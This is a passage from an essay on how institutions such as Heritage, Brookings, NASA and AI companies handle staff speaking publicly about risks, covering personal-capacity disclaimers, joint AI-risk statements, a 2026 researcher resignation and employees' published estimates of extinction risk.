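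James Carafano, who led the foreign policy team, denied that the position had changed. Heritage's president, Kevin Roberts, told The Dispatch that the one-voice policy had always been difficult to carry out, but that Heritage needed it because it spends its resources on bringing about change. That argument is reasonable for a group trying to pass a bill, but poor for one whose readers want to know how likely a catastrophe is. If six of a group's ten experts think AI is very dangerous and four don't, a one-voice policy makes all ten appear to think so. If two of the six then changed their minds, the group would go from overstating its experts' alarm to understating it.

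Brookings, another Washington think tank, has the opposite rule. Under its *Research independence and integrity policies*, the institution takes no positions on issues, and each publication represents only its authors' conclusions. One Brookings scholar could therefore put the chance of extinction from AI at 30% while a colleague put it at 0.1%.

Under this rule, a think tank has no official position that could be milder than its scholars' beliefs. It can still lean one way through whom it hires. Readers who see a famous institution's name on a cover may also assume that it endorses the contents.

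### Hansen and NASA's press office

James Hansen's dispute with NASA began after a speech that he opened by saying his views were his own and not NASA's. On December 6, 2005, he told a meeting of geophysicists in San Francisco that two to three degrees of warming could raise sea level by 25 meters. The same day, the NASA institute he led posted figures showing that 2005 was the warmest year in a century, and the Washington Post and ABC News soon reported them.

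Officials in NASA's headquarters press office told the institute to clear interviews and website postings with them first. One said he was "tired of Jim Hansen trying to run an independent press operation", according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008). When a public radio program asked to interview Hansen, the office offered his superiors instead, partly because it feared he would discuss policy as well as science, and the producers declined. Hansen still gave about 20 interviews that winter, including one to *60 Minutes*.

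Less famous scientists had more trouble. The inspector general's staff found that from late 2004 to early 2006 the press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science in the material it controlled. In 2005, for example, a scientist wanted to announce that the Antarctic ozone hole was the fifth largest on record, but headquarters staff wrote instead that it was smaller than in previous years. This was technically correct, but reporters then asked the scientist why the hole was smaller, although the study had found that it was growing. Another scientist expected trouble over a release about Arctic sea ice, so the first draft avoided emphasizing climate change. An official still added phrases such as "but this is not certain" after the scientific statements.

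The investigators interviewed 59 witnesses and read more than 10,000 pages. They found no credible evidence that NASA's leaders or the White House had ordered the edits. They also found no interference with the research itself, and none of the 287 authors in a related survey knew of any. The press officials blamed the long delays and weak press releases on badly written drafts, but the investigators found the scientists' account more persuasive. Specialists could therefore read the original findings in journals, while the public got a milder version.

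In March 2006, NASA adopted a policy that divides the authority to speak by subject (NASA, 2006). Only designated spokespeople may speak officially about policy, programs and budgets. Scientists may tell reporters their conclusions, and NASA takes no position on scientific questions. Employees need to label a view as personal only when it goes beyond their expertise or responsibilities. Press officers may edit a release but may not change the scientific data. Michael Griffin, then NASA's head, told staff that the policy guaranteed scientists' right to give their conclusions to the media. The Government Accountability Project (GAP), which defends whistleblowers, welcomed the right to express personal views but found the policy inadequate in six other areas.

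An AI company could copy NASA's division between researchers' conclusions and remarks about the organization's program, but warnings about AI often include both. A researcher might conclude that "AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone" and add, "My employer has no plan to prevent it." NASA's rules would leave the second statement to a spokesperson unless the researcher called it a personal view.

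### Whether listeners heed disclaimers

The inspector general's staff doubted that Hansen's disclaimer could separate him from NASA. He ran one of its leading research institutes on public money, so listeners were likely to infer that his views came from his work there, and reporters would expect NASA to answer for them. This was the staff's official judgment, and nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether such disclaimers change what people think the employer believes. The closest evidence is van der Bles and colleagues' finding that the word "estimated" had no detectable effect on readers. Readers may overlook a short disclaimer too.

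Listeners may also have good reason to discount a personal-capacity notice. It means that the speaker's words don't bind the employer, but the speaker is no less well informed. Hansen's audience presumably cared about his opinion because he had spent decades studying the climate, but they would be wrong to conclude that NASA as an institution agreed with him.

An experimenter could test for that mistake by showing people a warning from an AI company's researcher, with the notice included for only half of them. Everyone would then estimate the danger and guess the company's estimate. If the notice worked as intended, it would change the guesses about the company much more than people's own estimates of the danger.

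### Joint statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. People who put the risk at 1% or at 50% could all agree with the sentence, so the signatures made the concern respectable without showing how worried anybody was. Each person also signed alongside others, which matters to people who fear being blamed for a false alarm.

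Employees of AI companies made a more specific request in July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which they signed, asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It warned that once AI automates AI research, AI's capabilities might outrun people's ability to understand or control it. The employees wanted the means to slow down later but were not asking anyone to slow down yet.

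A statement by AI staff asking the US for a way to pace AI had 1,134 signers on July 28 (Stan, 2026). Its website later listed 1,171, and in September Nolan put the total at more than 1,300. The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement.

An Anthropic employee who signed was therefore publicly agreeing with the chief executive. That made signing safe, which probably helps explain why so many did, but it also makes each signature weaker evidence of what the signer privately believed. Some employees may even have felt they ought to sign. By contrast, most of the current employees who signed the 2024 "right to warn" letter, which challenged their employers, did so anonymously.

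The website also carries 76 comments, with a notice that they are personal and do not necessarily represent any company's views. The same people signed the shared text and wrote the comments at about the same time, which makes comparing the two unusually fair. In the shared text, they say that a good future "is not guaranteed". In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI describes "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and says that people must coordinate to slow it down if they are to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government gets involved.

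Gao's comment is much blunter than the statement, as one would expect if a joint statement can contain only what every signer accepts. But fewer than 7% of the signers left a comment, and they may be the ones with the strongest feelings. The other signers' views may have matched the statement exactly. The list of names also doesn't show how many employees read the statement and declined to sign.

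### Coxon's resignation and the replies

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon criticized the companies' safety work as unable to withstand the pressure to compete, not as fake. Coxon also objected to private companies deciding alone whether to build such systems.

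Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). He denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and the money he gave up makes the denial easier to believe, though it isn't evidence that he was right. An employee can also resign only once to back a warning, and doing so leaves the company with one fewer worried employee.

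Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied while remaining in his job. He wrote, "Jacob is correct here," and added that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He then switched from "we" to "I personally" when he put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

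A reader could easily miss the change of pronoun. Stanciuc first describes Hubinger as "a serving executive" speaking on the record about his employer, and only later notes that his estimate of the chance of extinction, above 10%, was personal. Someone who stopped reading early might well conclude that the estimate was Anthropic's.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, took more care. According to Nolan, he said he was posting in a personal capacity and not for the company. But most of his post was about other people's beliefs. He said that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Despite the disclaimer, this is testimony about what informed members of an institution believe, not a private opinion. Outsiders need such testimony to recognize institutional reticence.

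It is also one person's impression. Senior people may seem more concerned only because they feel safer saying so. Suppose a company has 100 senior and 1,000 junior employees, and 30% of each group are worried. If half of the worried senior staff speak up but only one in 20 of the worried junior staff do, colleagues will hear from 15 people in each group, and worry will seem ten times as common among senior staff.

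Senator Bernie Sanders soon agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. He cited what "the very people building this technology" admit, without distinguishing staff from their companies.

Later that month, Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected video statements from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In one, Neel Nanda of DeepMind said AI had at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The speakers also said AI companies celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge caution.

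Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown in the same month, and Sam Altman quickly agreed with it. Coxon's influence on this is hard to judge, because both companies had endorsed the July statement weeks before he resigned, and the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed people. Both companies released new models in September, although OpenAI held back a more powerful one. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies' idea of pacing the frontier was "don't speed up a lot". He thought they were exaggerating how much they needed one another's agreement to slow down.

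### Public stands or persuasion from inside

A year earlier, AI safety researchers had argued online about whether employees of AI companies should take public stands. Some wanted employees to say openly that the race to build superhuman AI should stop. They argued that governments were failing to act partly because nobody could tell how many of the companies' experts wanted a halt.

Nanda disagreed. He thought a ban had little chance of passing and that other policies would do more good. He also expected a public call for a ban to go unnoticed or, if his colleagues noticed it, to do harm. Senior managers might come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them about decisions that mattered more. He thought it would be more effective to write an internal memo or show colleagues examples of AI systems behaving alarmingly.

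Nate Soares replied that officials notice what company researchers leave out. Many people at AI companies say the risk is large, but very few say they would like everyone to stop, themselves included, and that they carry on only because others will. Soares accepted that an honest attempt to change opinion inside a company might do more good than a public statement by a little-known employee. But he wanted researchers who believe the situation is crazy to say so when they appear on podcasts, even in passing. If a company forbade this, he thought they should consider resigning and giving the ban as their reason.

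Nanda's answer is a rare first-hand description of reticence. Companies generally let staff talk to the media only if they trust them not to embarrass the company, so he avoids some subjects and chooses his words carefully on others. He tries to say only true things. He conceded that people who took his interviews for his full opinion might draw wrong conclusions. He regretted this but thought his influence inside the company was worth it. Under the definitions used here, this counts as distortion even if everything he says is true.

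Other participants had different experiences. A researcher who had left OpenAI recalled a vague fear of speaking publicly while there, even when they did not much mind whether they kept the job. In hindsight, there was often nothing specific to fear. The researcher had come to think that working quietly from inside achieves little and can strengthen the taboo. An Anthropic employee who favored a worldwide moratorium reported saying so regularly at work, with few social consequences, but doubted that people at other companies could do the same.

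Some participants opposed a pause. One, an OpenAI employee, thought AI had only a tiny chance of killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades, felt good about speeding up the technology, and objected that a pause would deprive people of its benefits. Another still wanted AI companies' employees to feel free to call for a pause.

Nanda said he would be shocked if more than 50 of the thousands of employees at AI companies publicly asked for every such company to be shut down. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* made a much weaker request, so its 1,300 signatures don't prove him wrong. His own video is consistent with his earlier view, since he had objected to campaigning for a ban, not to naming the danger. The events of 2026 suggest that researchers can state a high estimate of the risk without immediately losing their jobs, but they don't show whether demanding a stop would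 be as safe.

Outsiders also can't compare the results of the two approaches. If Nanda persuaded a senior manager to test a model for another month, the public would probably never find out. Internal persuasion may well do more good than a public statement, but while it goes on, voters and legislators learn nothing about what the persuader believes.

### Joe Carlsmith's terms

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes an attempt to keep writing independently while working at an AI company. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. Before starting, he agreed on rules for his writing. Anthropic must approve anything he publishes about his work there. He can write freely on other subjects,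 including AI risk, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications staff informally up to date on what he plans to write about AI.

He used this freedom at once in the essay announcing the move, where he put the chance that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future in double digits. He wrote that Anthropic had a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important part in it, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He had shown the essay to communications staff at both employers before publishing it, so at least one AI company was willing to hire someone who had just said this about it.

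Carlsmith thought he would probably be more explicit about loss of control than Anthropic was, but he granted that the company should use its "crying danger" points carefully, because people find its technical judgments about misalignment unusually credible. He was asking for Ball's division of labor, in which individuals speak bluntly and the institution issues warnings more sparingly.

He expected some problems to remain despite the written rules. Informal pressure might still discourage him, he would not be able to share confidential information, and people would scrutinize his opinions more closely once he worked for an AI company. If he found he could not write as he wished, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

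Working at a company can also change what a person believes. Carlsmith worried about spending his days among people with similar opinions and about holding shares that would lose value if the industry did. A disclaimer doesn't solve this problem, because someone who has sincerely adopted the employer's view will repeat it when speaking personally. Carlsmith had published his main views before he joined, so readers can compare them with what he writes later. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably.

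Carlsmith's last worry was that people would take his job as an endorsement of Anthropic, and he wrote the essay partly to prevent this. One commenter said the essay read as a full justification for not working there, while another thought he had merely weighed the objections differently. Most people who hear where he works will never read the essay, and for them the job may be the only evidence of what he thinks.

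### Who benefits

This separation lets Carlsmith publish a frightening estimate without first persuading his colleagues, and it spares Anthropic from having to defend that estimate to investors. It can also give the company unearned credit for candor while leaving it free to disown what was said, even if nobody planned this. Officials who admire Anthropic's frankness may be thinking of Hubinger's post, but an investor who complains about the post can expect to be told that Hubinger was speaking for himself.

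The arrangement also suits some employees much better than others. Carlsmith had a following and a long list of publications when he negotiated his terms. Hubinger runs a team that Anthropic would struggle to replace. A new graduate whose visa depends on the job may decide to say nothing under the same written policy. Joint statements protect such people best because a thousand signers are hard to punish, but these statements also reveal the least about what any one signer believes.

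People who think AI risk is exaggerated also complain that the personal statements that become famous are likely to be more alarming than the average employee's opinion, even if the official ones are milder. An engineer who considers extinction very unlikely has the same right to post a personal opinion as Coxon did, but reporters rarely write about an employee who is staying in the job and isn't worried.

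A company could clear up much of the confusion by responding to its staff's public statements. After Hubinger's post, Anthropic could have said that it shared his estimate, that it had a lower one, or that its leaders disagreed. In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged only that concern about existential risk existed "within our organization", without adopting or rejecting his figure.
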